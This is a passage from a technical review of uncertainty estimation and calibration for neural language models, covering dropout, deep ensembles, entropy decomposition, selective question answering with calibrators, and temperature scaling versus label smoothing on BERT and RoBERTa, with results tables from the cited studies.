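The paper's main measurements were on ten regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. Dropout matched or beat two specialized Bayesian approximations on all of them, except for a slightly larger prediction error on one. For classification, the paper gave an example in which an image of the digit 1 was rotated in twelve steps. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Across 100 passes on the images classified as 5, the scores of the competing digits overlapped, and the softmax probabilities could vary across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.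 A single pass could therefore have shown high confidence in any of these digits. The example does not measure how well the spread predicts errors.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, questioned the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argued that a distribution over plausible weights must depend on the training data, but developers often choose the dropout rate without reference to that data. They found it more natural to see dropout as an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, but with shared weights. This raised the question of whether separate networks would do better.

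Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build a deep ensemble by training several networks of the same design on the same data and averaging their probabilities. They recommend five networks, which differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. Giving each network its own random resample of the data, a common technique with other kinds of ensemble, made the results worse, because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The full method also trains on inputs altered slightly to increase the loss, but they found that this step helped only in some cases.

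On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network had an error rate of 22.2%. An ensemble of five networks reduced it to 19.1%, and ten to 18.7%. Five networks also gave better probability estimates, lowering the negative log-likelihood from 0.96 to 0.81. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. As the ensemble grew, its predictions on the letters became more evenly spread, whereas dropout continued to classify some letters confidently as digits. Five networks require five times the training, storage and computation of one.

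The top probability of an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. If one member gives two classes (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.3, 0.7), their top probabilities average 0.8, but the averaged prediction is (0.6, 0.4), with a confidence of 0.6. Disagreement about the top class therefore lowers confidence, which helps if the members are overconfident. However, the size of the reduction depends on how much they disagree, and unlike temperature scaling, averaging does not adjust confidence to match the observed accuracy.

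### Splitting the entropy

The averaged prediction hides the disagreement that produced it, but the separate predictions contain enough information to recover it. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄(k) · log p̄(k).

Since p̄(k) is the average of the members' probabilities pₘ(k), this equals

H(p̄) = −(1/M) · Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) · log p̄(k).

Now replace log p̄(k) with log pₘ(k) − log(pₘ(k)/p̄(k)), which is the same quantity. The first part gives the entropy of each member, and the second measures how far each member is from the average:

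H(p̄) = (1/M) · Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) · Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) · log(pₘ(k)/p̄(k)).

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It is the average amount one would learn about the predicted answer by finding out which member made the prediction. It is never negative and is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same quantity, summed over members instead of averaged, to find images on which their networks disagreed.

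Two pairs of members show what the split adds. The entropies are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

| Members' probabilities for two classes | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so they have the same MaxProb and total entropy. In the first pair, the members are fairly confident in opposite answers, which suggests that the training data did not determine which is correct. In the second, both members give the two answers about equal probability. Researchers usually interpret the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, due to ignorance, and the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, due to chance.

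Mutual information can miss errors that ensemble members share. If both members give (0.9, 0.1) and the second class is correct, the mutual information is zero even though both favor the wrong class. This can easily happen when networks have the same design and training data.

The calculation also depends on a short list of mutually exclusive classes. If the two classes were the strings "1879" and "the year 1879", the first pair of members would agree on the answer and differ only in wording, but the mutual information would still be 0.368. Each sum over k has two terms here, but a sum over every possible free-form answer would have far too many to compute.

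### From labels and tags to programs

One of the first broad tests on language came from Xiao and Wang (2018), in *Quantifying Uncertainties in Natural Language Processing Tasks*. They split variance instead of entropy. For each input, their network predicts both a value μ and the variance σ² of the noise around it. They then run it several times with dropout:

total variance ≈ variance of the μ values across passes + average of the σ² values.

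If two passes predict ratings of 3 and 5 stars for a review, each with a noise variance of 0.5, the variance of the predictions is 1 and the average noise variance is 0.5. Xiao and Wang call these model uncertainty and data uncertainty. Classification has no numeric rating, so they add random noise of a predicted size to the scores before the softmax and use the average variance of that noise to approximate data uncertainty.

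They tested each half of the method separately, then together. The two review tasks use squared error. Named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organizations, uses F1, an average of precision and the share of names found. Language modeling uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. A higher score is better for F1, and a lower score is better for the other two measures.

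| Task | Ordinary network | Dropout averaging | Predicted noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp 2013 ratings, squared error | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| IMDB ratings, squared error | 3.62 | 3.20 | 3.74 | 3.13 |
| Named entities, F1 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Next-word prediction, perplexity | 82.7 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.2 |

Using both parts reduced the squared error by between 13.5% and 26.4% on four review datasets, and most of the gain came from dropout. When Xiao and Wang treated the same ratings as classes, the gains were marginal, perhaps because there were so few possible outputs.

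Dropout made the results worse for named entities. The network averaged each word's tag probabilities over the passes and picked the best tag. A name counts as correct only if all its words have the right tags, and Xiao and Wang suggest that averaging word by word may lose the consistency between neighboring tags that a single pass preserves. A method that works for one label can therefore make results worse when the answer has several connected parts.

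These measurements assess the quality of the predictions but do not test whether the uncertainty estimates identify the mistakes. The closest evidence is that the estimated noise was higher for the types of tag that the network predicted less accurately. It also tended to be higher for words whose tag varied in the training data. For example, "Hong" begins place, organization, person and miscellaneous names in that data, while "defended" is never part of a name.

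Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, tested whether uncertainty predicts mistakes in a semantic parser, which translates ordinary language into a formal one. They used the IFTTT dataset, where the parser turns requests such as "turn android phone to full volume at 7am monday to friday" into small automation programs, and the DJANGO dataset, where it turns descriptions into lines of Python code. Their parser writes its output token by token rather than choosing from a set of candidates.

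To apply dropout anyway, they kept the parser's chosen output fixed, recomputed its probability in 30 passes, and used the variance of these probabilities to measure uncertainty. This avoids summing over alternative programs, but the measure is imperfect because the variance cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability. An output with a very low average probability must therefore have a low variance, however uncertain the output is.

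Dong and colleagues combined variance with other features, including the effect of random noise on the network, the probability of the output sequence, the probability of its least likely token, the number of unknown words in the request, and how evenly probability was spread over the ten best outputs. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to turn these features into a confidence score, using examples held out from the parser's training. Watson had combined the outputs of its scoring programs in much the same way.

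They then measured the Spearman correlation between confidence and output quality, which equals 1 when both rank the outputs in the same order. They scored quality by F1 against a reference program for IFTTT and by exact match for DJANGO.

| Confidence score | IFTTT | DJANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability alone | 0.477 | 0.694 |
| Trained model, all features | 0.625 | 0.793 |
| Without model-uncertainty features | 0.595 | 0.759 |
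| Without data-uncertainty features | 0.610 | 0.787 |
| Without input-uncertainty features | 0.608 | 0.785 |

The trained model was clearly better than sequence probability, and removing any one group of features made it only slightly worse. Removing the model-uncertainty group did the most harm, but that group included the sequence probability as well as dropout and noise, so the result does not isolate the effect of dropout. Comparing single features is more direct. Dropout variance correlated with quality at 0.59 on IFTTT, against 0.52 for the probability feature, and at 0.76 against 0.73 on DJANGO. The two features were closely correlated with each other, at 0.84 and 0.89, so the 30 extra passes mostly repeated information that one pass already provided.

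The gain from combining features is more convincing than the gain from dropout, although the comparison somewhat favors the trained model, because it was fitted to labeled examples and the sequence probability was not. Reference programs also made the outputs easier to grade than free-form answers in ordinary language.

### Dropout against temperature scaling on BERT

Researchers later tried dropout on systems that mark spans in a passage and on current language models, and they tried ensembles on machine translation. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) compares the older methods with a new variant of dropout that reduces the network's attention to unstable tokens. The comparison covers classification with BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018.

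The comparison covers three tasks. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in SST-2 it is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The third task uses SQuAD 2.0, but BERT only classified each question as answerable or unanswerable from the passage, without marking an answer span. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to that classification. The results therefore do not show whether BERT could find the answer, or whether its confidence in a particular span would have been reliable.

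The ECE, with 15 bins, was:

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 (answerable or not) | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncorrected | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Dropout lowered the calibration error on all three tasks, but both dropout and the ensemble had much higher error than temperature scaling. The benefit of dropout also depended on the set-up: in a separate baseline with a dropout rate of 0.1 throughout the network, the error rose to 0.090 on MNLI but fell to 0.039 on SST-2. The new variant had a slightly higher error than the ten-pass dropout in the table on every task.

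BERT took 63 milliseconds to process a batch, and temperature scaling added less than a millisecond. The new variant, which also makes ten passes, took 1,427 milliseconds.

A lower ECE did not always mean that confidence ranked predictions better. Compared with uncorrected BERT, dropout reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, from 0.319 to 0.315 on SQuAD 2.0 but increased it from 0.145 to 0.148 on MNLI. Temperature scaling left the area at 0.319 on SQuAD 2.0, because it cannot change the ranking when there are only two classes, and changed it by less than 0.001 on MNLI, which has three.

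Before temperature scaling, BERT's confidence in its answerability classifications barely predicted whether they were correct. At a threshold of 0.9, it classified 47% of the questions with 70% accuracy, and at 0.7, it classified 78% with 69% accuracy. After scaling, none of the 5,937 questions reached 0.9, so an operator who kept that threshold would have received no answers. But the lower confidences matched BERT's accuracy better, since it had been right only 70% of the time when it was more than 90% confident.

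Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error more than dropout did on data from other sources, but the remaining error could be large. HANS consists of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on overlapping words. Uncorrected BERT had an ECE of 0.309 on HANS, compared with 0.251 with dropout and 0.228 with temperature scaling. On ANLI, another deliberately difficult set, the figures were 0.421, 0.392 and 0.341. The temperature came from validation data on which BERT was right far more often, so it corrected only part of the overconfidence on these harder examples.

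## Selective question answering over passage spans, 2020 to 2022

Temperature scaling corrected only part of BERT's overconfidence on sentence pairs unlike those in its validation data. Readers, which answer a question by marking a span of a passage, have the same weakness, and in practice they receive a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They also choose among thousands of spans, many of which are slight variations of the same answer.

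A question-answering model built on BERT gives each token of the passage one score as the start of the answer and another as its end. A span's score is the start score of its first token plus the end score of its last token, and MaxProb is the probability of the highest-scoring span.

### A test that mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, on SQuAD. They tested it on 4,000 new SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from a dataset it had not trained on. They repeated this test with five such datasets: NewsQA (news articles), TriviaQA (trivia questions with text from the web), SearchQA (*Jeopardy!* clues with web snippets), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and Natural Questions.

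The experiment assumes that a developer cannot foresee which unfamiliar questions users will ask, but can collect unfamiliar questions of another kind. In each run, the developer has 2,000 labeled questions from one of five datasets, and the test uses a different one of the five. The main results are averages over all 20 pairings.

The reader correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, between 40% and 48% of those in each of four other datasets, and 18% of those in SearchQA. Its accuracy on the mixtures averaged 59.9%. Rejecting every question from outside SQuAD would discard many correct answers. Kamath and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize SQuAD questions and used its output as the confidence score. At 80% accuracy, that system answered only 37.9% of the questions, about ten percentage points less than with MaxProb.

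Their main proposal was a calibrator that predicts whether the reader's answer is right. It changes the confidence attached to the answer but not the answer itself. The calibrator is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its seven features are the reader's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the reader had not trained on and 1,600 from the known dataset, and used another 400 of each to choose its settings.

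They compared the calibrator with Monte Carlo dropout, which ran the model 30 times with random units switched off. One confidence score was the mean probability of the chosen span over the 30 runs. Another was the variance of that probability, with low variance counted as high confidence. One version of the calibrator also used the dropout results as features.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Area under risk-coverage curve (lower is better) |
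|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.5 |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.3 |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD and the known dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.5 |
| Dropout mean | 57.5% | 29.6% | 18.4 |
| Dropout variance | 24.5% | 15.4% | 28.1 |
| Calibrator with dropout features, trained on both | 60.0% | 35.0% | 17.3 |
| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.6 |

The last row describes an ideal score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Since 59.9% of the answers were right, the system could release all the right answers and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total, for a coverage of 59.9 / 0.8 = 74.9%. The best calibrator closed a little under half of the gap between MaxProb and this limit.

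Training the calibrator on SQuAD alone gave it a 5.4-point advantage over MaxProb, and adding the known dataset raised this to 7.8 points. The dropout mean did slightly better than the calibrator without dropout features and needed no extra labels, but it required 30 runs of the reader per question.

A developer could also use the 2,000 extra questions to train the reader itself. With MaxProb, this raised coverage at 80% accuracy to only 51.8%, so the calibrator seemed a better use of the data. The case for the calibrator is weaker when dropout is available. The retrained reader with the dropout mean reached 59.6% coverage at 80% accuracy, almost the same as the best calibrator, although at 90% accuracy it covered 30.4% of questions and the calibrator covered 35.0%.

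### Why one threshold does not suit both kinds of question

At a MaxProb of 0.6, the reader was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other, unfamiliar datasets. If an operator wants 80% accuracy, a threshold of 0.6 therefore lets through acceptable SQuAD answers along with much less reliable answers from the other datasets. Raising the threshold removes the unreliable answers, but also SQuAD answers that would have met the target.

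MaxProb was lower on average for unfamiliar questions, but not by enough. At 80% accuracy, 62% of the questions the system answered using MaxProb came from SQuAD, compared with 68% using the calibrator. Given the coverage figures, the system answered roughly 2,400 SQuAD questions and 1,500 unfamiliar ones out of 8,000 with MaxProb, and about 3,000 and 1,450 with the calibrator. Nearly all of the calibrator's gain therefore came from SQuAD questions that MaxProb had excluded.

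If the problem is uneven confidence across the two groups, the calibrator should have little advantage when all the questions come from one group. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the share of SQuAD questions. The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb was close to zero when the questions were all from SQuAD or all unfamiliar, and much larger for mixtures.

Feature ablations also suggest that the calibrator adjusted for the kind of question. Removing passage length lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, while removing the top probability lowered it only to 55.5%. Passage length varies greatly between datasets, and longer passages also contain more candidate spans. Removing the top probability had little effect because the next four probabilities carry much of the same information. Removing all five lowered coverage to 24.6%.

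Some known datasets were more useful than others. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use text from the web, helped each other the most, while no dataset helped much with HotpotQA. The calibrator still did better than MaxProb in all 20 pairings.

The advice changes if the developer can get labeled examples of the questions users will actually ask. Training the reader on these examples and using MaxProb gave an area under the risk-coverage curve of 16.4, while training a calibrator on them gave 17.9 (lower is better).

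### Why agreement between dropout passes can mislead

At 80% accuracy, the dropout mean had more than twice the coverage of the dropout variance, though both came from the same 30 passes. Kamath and colleagues do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that low variance shows only that the passes assign similar probabilities to the span, and those probabilities may all be low.

Suppose three dropout passes give the chosen span for one question probabilities of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09, and the chosen span for another 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65. The means are 0.10 and 0.80, so the dropout mean rates the second answer as more certain. The variances are about 0.00007 and 0.015, so the variance score rates the first as much more certain, even though every pass gave it a low probability.

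This problem is worse when there are many candidates. The top probability is at least 0.5 with two classes, but it can be close to zero with the thousands of spans in a passage, which forces the variance close to zero as well.

Variance is a useful score in some tasks. In the semantic parsing experiments of Dong and colleagues, it predicted the quality of programs slightly better than their probability did. It is also safer to use as one feature of a calibrator than alone, because the calibrator can treat a low variance differently depending on the accompanying probabilities.

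### Right answers marked wrong

All of these coverage figures use exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it matches a reference answer almost word for word. Kamath and colleagues checked how often this rule caused apparent overconfidence. For two of the pairings, they inspected a random 100 of the 1,000 wrong answers with the highest confidence.

With NewsQA as the known dataset and TriviaQA as the unknown one, 62% of the most confident errors sampled were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans that should have counted as right. With HotpotQA as the unknown dataset, 34% were. These percentages may be lower for errors in general, but the most confident errors matter most for selective prediction because a high threshold does not remove them. If the required accuracy is 90%, a system can give only one wrong answer for every nine right ones, and each acceptable answer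 marked wrong counts toward that limit.

SQuAD is less affected by this problem because its test questions usually have several reference answers. In a thesis on the same experiments, *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, Kamath (2020) suggests that several references per question would also resolve most of the mismatches in the other datasets.

Kamath and colleagues found that MaxProb was too low on SQuAD when they accepted any of the reference answers, and well calibrated when they accepted only one. This fits the way readers are trained, with only one reference answer for each SQuAD question. A reader has to divide its probability among spans that annotators might equally well have chosen. For example, it might give 0.6 to "14 March 1879" and 0.4 to "March 1879". If the test accepts both, the reader is certain to be right, but its MaxProb is only 0.6.

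More lenient grading of SQuAD questions therefore explains part of the gap between 80% and 45% accuracy at the same MaxProb. It does not explain the whole gap, because MaxProb was still too high on the other datasets when every question had a single reference answer.

In some of the sampled abstentions, low confidence was also justified even though the reader's answer was right. On HotpotQA, the passage contained only one plausible answer in 65% of these cases. One question asked for a length, and the passage mentioned only one, so the reader could have found it without combining the facts as the question intended. On TriviaQA, 25% of the passages did not contain enough evidence for the answer. Another 45% required linking mentions that were far apart, such as "the tire company" and "Michelin", which SQuAD and NewsQA rarely require.

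### Giving the calibrator more information

A calibrator with seven features has almost no information about the content of the question. Zhang, Gong and Choi (*Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, 2021) added an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the question and passage together. They computed it by averaging the reader's final internal values over all tokens. Some versions also included an embedding of a paraphrase, made by translating the question or the passage into French or German and back.

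They used a different kind of tree-based calibrator, and their baseline had 17 features, including dropout results. The first two columns of numbers below come from calibrators trained and tested on SQuAD and HotpotQA, and the last two come from testing the same calibrators on four other datasets. "Accuracy" here is the share of answers the calibrator correctly classified as right or wrong.

| Information used | Accuracy | Coverage at 80% answer accuracy | Accuracy, other datasets | Coverage, other datasets |
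|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 58.2% | 38.4% | 56.8% | 38.3% |
| 17 probability, dropout and length features | 62.6% | 40.9% | 61.2% | 39.7% |
| Embedding | 65.8% | 43.1% | 63.7% | 41.6% |
| Embedding and 17 features | 67.4% | 43.3% | 65.4% | 42.7% |
| The same, with a paraphrased passage | 69.2% | 44.3% | 67.6% | 43.9% |

These coverage figures come from a different selection of questions than those of Kamath and colleagues, so the two are not directly comparable. Within the table, each addition helped, and most of the gain carried over to datasets the calibrator was not trained on.

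One variant used an embedding from a general-purpose BERT model and learned only from examples of questions the reader had got right or wrong, without access to the reader's probabilities or internal values. It classified 63.5% of the answers correctly, more than MaxProb or the 17 features. Zhang and colleagues conclude that information about the question and passage might be more useful than the reader's confidence.

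Much of that information may be about which dataset a question comes from. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the embeddings, SQuAD and HotpotQA separated almost completely, while right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. The reader model is right more often on SQuAD than on HotpotQA, so recognizing the dataset would improve the predictions even if the embedding contained nothing about the individual answer.

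The gains were less general on adversarial questions, for which researchers had added a misleading sentence to each SQuAD passage. The new features raised the calibrator's accuracy from 52.4% to 62.8% when it trained on such questions, but to just 54.9% when it trained only on ordinary questions from several datasets.

Calibrators also had difficulty with unanswerable questions, which the confidence thresholds of Kamath and colleagues had hardly identified. Zhang and colleagues trained calibrators directly on SQuAD 2.0 to judge the answers of a reader trained only on answerable questions. The calibrator using the 17 features reached 57.6% accuracy, and the best version with embeddings reached 62.6%. About half the questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the passage, and this reader gets all of those wrong, so a calibrator could reach at least about 50% by always predicting "wrong".

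Zhang and colleagues also tested two systems on questions with no passage supplied. One searched Wikipedia and selected a span from the text it found. The other, a small version of T5, wrote an answer from the question alone, and its basic confidence score was the sequence probability.

| System | Answers right | Calibrator accuracy | Coverage at 80% answer accuracy | Best possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
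| Search and span selection | 41.0% | 77.3% | 30.5% | 51.3% |
| T5 | 25.5% | 91.6% | 11.3% | 31.9% |

The last column is the share of right answers divided by 0.8. Calibrator accuracy was higher for T5, partly because T5 was wrong so often that predicting "wrong" for every answer would have scored 74.5%. The span-based system answered far more questions at the required accuracy and came closer to its best possible coverage. Calibrator accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare systems that differ in how often they are right.

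### Using the words that influenced the answer

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, considered a developer who can run a question-answering model but cannot inspect or retrain it, and who has a few hundred labeled examples of the new questions. Their calibrator used the influence of individual words on the model's answer.

To measure this influence, they used a method called LIME, which hides random sets of tokens and records how the reader's prediction changes. It then approximates the reader near the original input with a simple formula:

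g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ · zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is 1 if token i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so φᵢ estimates how much that token contributes to the prediction. LIME gives more weight to versions closer to the original. Ye and Durrett summed the contributions by part of speech and location (for example, over all proper nouns in the question) and gave these sums to a random forest along with the probabilities, lengths and word types.

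The approach suits adversarial SQuAD questions particularly well because the misleading sentence usually resembles the question but contains the wrong names. If the proper nouns in the question strongly influenced the model's answer, the model was less likely to have been misled.

Ye and Durrett trained a SQuAD reader based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and used 500 questions from each new dataset to train the calibrator. They scored answers by F1, which, unlike exact match, gives partial credit for overlapping words. The table shows the area under the curve of average F1 against coverage, where higher is better.

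| Information used | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Probabilities and lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| The same, with word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, with LIME contributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

The contributions helped a great deal on the adversarial questions but added only one or two points on the more natural datasets. They also required a lot of computation, since LIME ran the reader 2,048 times for each question, compared with 30 for dropout.

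A calibrator can do worse than MaxProb when it has little training data. With 100 training examples instead of 500, the calibrator that used only probabilities and lengths scored 74.8 on TriviaQA and 75.2 on HotpotQA, below MaxProb on both. The version with LIME contributions still beat MaxProb, at 77.2 and 76.5. But the calibrators Ye and Durrett trained on adversarial SQuAD did worse than MaxProb when transferred to TriviaQA or HotpotQA, with or without LIME contributions.

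If the developer can retrain the reader, that is often better than adding a calibrator. Retraining on the same 500 questions and then using MaxProb gave scores of 92.7, 77.6 and 82.5 on the three datasets. The LIME calibrator was slightly better only on TriviaQA. Much of the benefit came from better answers. On adversarial SQuAD, the reader's average F1 rose from 68.0 to 84.3.

Ye and Durrett also repeated Kamath and colleagues' mixed test with their RoBERTa reader. They tried nine combinations of known and test datasets, including three in which the two were the same. The simple calibrator beat MaxProb in all nine, and the LIME version beat both. For example, with TriviaQA as the known dataset and HotpotQA as the test dataset, MaxProb scored 87.6, the simple calibrator 88.7 and the LIME version 92.1. *CATfOOD* (2023) later extended the approach to readers whose internal values are available,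 and added embeddings of the most influential words.

### Whether anything reliably beats MaxProb

The calibrators had done best on mixtures of question-answering datasets. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared them with MaxProb and dropout on 17 datasets for answering questions, classifying the relation between two sentences, and detecting duplicate questions or sentences. They concluded that no method beat MaxProb both consistently and by a considerable margin.

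For question answering, they trained BERT-base on SQuAD and tested it separately on SQuAD, on the five datasets that Kamath and colleagues had used, and on adversarial questions. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better:

| Confidence score | SQuAD | Five other datasets, average | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.71 | 46.73 | 33.69 |
| Dropout, 30 passes | 6.00 | 44.35 | 33.05 |
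| Calibrator using probabilities and lengths | 6.15 | 45.93 | 33.27 |
| Calibrator using the full text | 14.72 | 60.31 | 47.87 |

Dropout did best in all three columns, and the calibrator with simple features also beat MaxProb in each, but the differences were small. The larger failures were on other tasks. For a model trained to recognize duplicate questions from the website Quora, dropout lowered the area from 31.72 to 23.61 on other data but raised it from 60.9 to 62.52 on adversarial pairs. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the dropout passes were so inaccurate on the adversarial pairs that averaging them made the confidence worse. For a model trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, dropout was also slightly worse than MaxProb on unfamiliar data.

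These results are consistent with the advantage Kamath and colleagues found. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on data like the model's own training data and did not mix familiar and unfamiliar questions in one test. When Kamath and colleagues tested on unmixed questions, their calibrator had almost no advantage either. For span-based readers, the evidence favors a calibrator over MaxProb when the questions are mixed and there is enough labeled data from more than one source, but it does not support the same choice for every task.

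The poor performance of the calibrator that used the full text is harder to reconcile with the success of embeddings. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the text of questions answered correctly does not differ much from the text of those answered wrongly, whereas the probabilities are a more direct signal. The test data may also explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained on two datasets together, so the text could indicate which dataset a question came from and therefore how often the reader was right on that dataset. This clue does not help on SQuAD alone, where every question comes from the same dataset.

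## Calibration on fixed answer lists: BERT, RoBERTa and T5, 2020 to 2022

Selective prediction mainly requires correct answers to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Between 2020 and 2022, another group of studies tested whether the probabilities of pretrained models were also well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the models were right. A pretrained model learns first from large amounts of unlabeled text and then from examples of a particular task. These studies measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In all of them, the model chose from a fixed list of two or three labels, four sentence endings or a set of candidate answers.

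Guo and colleagues had found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated. BERT was far larger than the language classifiers it replaced, so there was some reason to expect poor calibration.

### BERT and RoBERTa on familiar and shifted data

Desai and Durrett compared four models. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) has 382,000 parameters and ESIM has 4 million, and neither is pretrained apart from its word vectors. BERT and RoBERTa each have about 110 million parameters.

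Every model learned three tasks, each with one test set from the same source as the training data and a shifted one from a different source. The first task was to decide how two sentences are related. The models trained on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and the shifted test set was MNLI, which covers many kinds of speech and writing. The second task was to recognize paraphrases. The models trained on pairs of questions from Quora, and the shifted test set contained pairs of tweets.

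The third task is the closest to question answering. In SWAG, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options. HellaSWAG has the same format, but its creators designed the examples to exploit the statistical biases of pretrained models. The ECE, in percent and averaged over five training runs, was:

| Model | SNLI | MNLI (shifted) | Quora | Twitter (shifted) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
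|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.02 | 8.79 | 3.37 | 9.79 | 5.98 | 40.37 |
| ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 3.65 | 8.38 | 7.01 | 19.57 |
| BERT | 2.54 | 7.03 | 2.71 | 8.51 | 2.49 | 12.62 |
| RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 9.55 | 1.76 | 11.93 |

BERT and RoBERTa had an ECE below 3% on familiar data without any correction, so they were not badly overconfident despite their size. On the shifted sets, they were usually better calibrated than the small models, although ESIM did slightly better on the tweets.

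RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% on SWAG to 42% on HellaSWAG, where guessing would give 25%. If nearly all of its calibration error on HellaSWAG was overconfidence, its average confidence there was about 54%. Its confidence therefore fell a lot on the harder questions, but less than its accuracy did. The same assumption gives an average confidence of 73% for DA, whose accuracy was 32%.

The HellaSWAG result also depends heavily on which questions are tested. Desai and Durrett tested on one half of the dataset's development questions and used the other half for tuning. In an appendix, they report that on the tuning half RoBERTa had 59% accuracy and an ECE of 5.7%, and BERT's ECE was 2.2% instead of 12.6%. Each half has about 5,000 questions, so chance cannot plausibly explain the 17-point difference in RoBERTa's accuracy. The two halves probably contain different kinds of question.

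### Softer targets in training

Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fitted number, worked well on familiar data, reducing RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG from 1.76% to 0.76%. On HellaSWAG, the ECE only fell from 11.93% to 11.22%, because the temperature was fitted on SWAG. The best temperature for RoBERTa was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG. With two options whose scores are 2 and 0, a temperature of 1.10 lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.86, while 2.77 lowers it to 0.67.

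Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which changes the training instead of correcting the scores afterwards. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label. Label smoothing takes a small share α away from the correct label and divides it equally among the rest. With K labels,

target = 1 − α for the correct label, and α / (K − 1) for each other label.

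They used α = 0.1, so with three labels the target changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). A SWAG question has four endings, so each wrong ending has a target of about 0.033.

The new target removes the incentive toward overconfidence that Guo and colleagues identified. The ordinary penalty, −log p, keeps falling as the correct label's probability p approaches 1. With the smoothed target, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. With four options, this happens when the correct option's score exceeds each of the others by log(0.9 / 0.033), or about 3.3, and any larger gap increases the penalty.

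For RoBERTa, the ECE in percent with each combination of methods was:

| Training | SNLI | MNLI (shifted) | Quora | Twitter (shifted) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.93 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 9.55 | 1.76 | 11.93 |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 0.84 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 7.86 | 0.76 | 11.22 |
| Label smoothing | 6.38 | 4.50 | 6.11 | 8.91 | 8.81 | 2.14 |
| Label smoothing, then temperature scaling | 8.70 | 5.93 | 8.69 | 5.31 | 11.40 | 2.23 |

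Label smoothing reduced the error on HellaSWAG to 2.14%, less than a fifth of its previous value, but raised it on SWAG from 1.76% to 8.81%. The error there probably rose because label smoothing discourages high confidence on every question, including those the model almost always gets right. Desai and Durrett conclude that label smoothing is generally the better choice for shifted data. The table supports this for HellaSWAG and, less strongly, for the tweets, but on MNLI ordinary training with temperature scaling was better.

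A developer has to choose between the two methods before knowing how unfamiliar the questions will be. Label smoothing does not detect unfamiliar questions, and the value 0.1 was not fitted to HellaSWAG. It reduces confidence in general, and the reduction happened to be about the right size for HellaSWAG, so the very low error on that set is partly luck.

### Smaller and larger models

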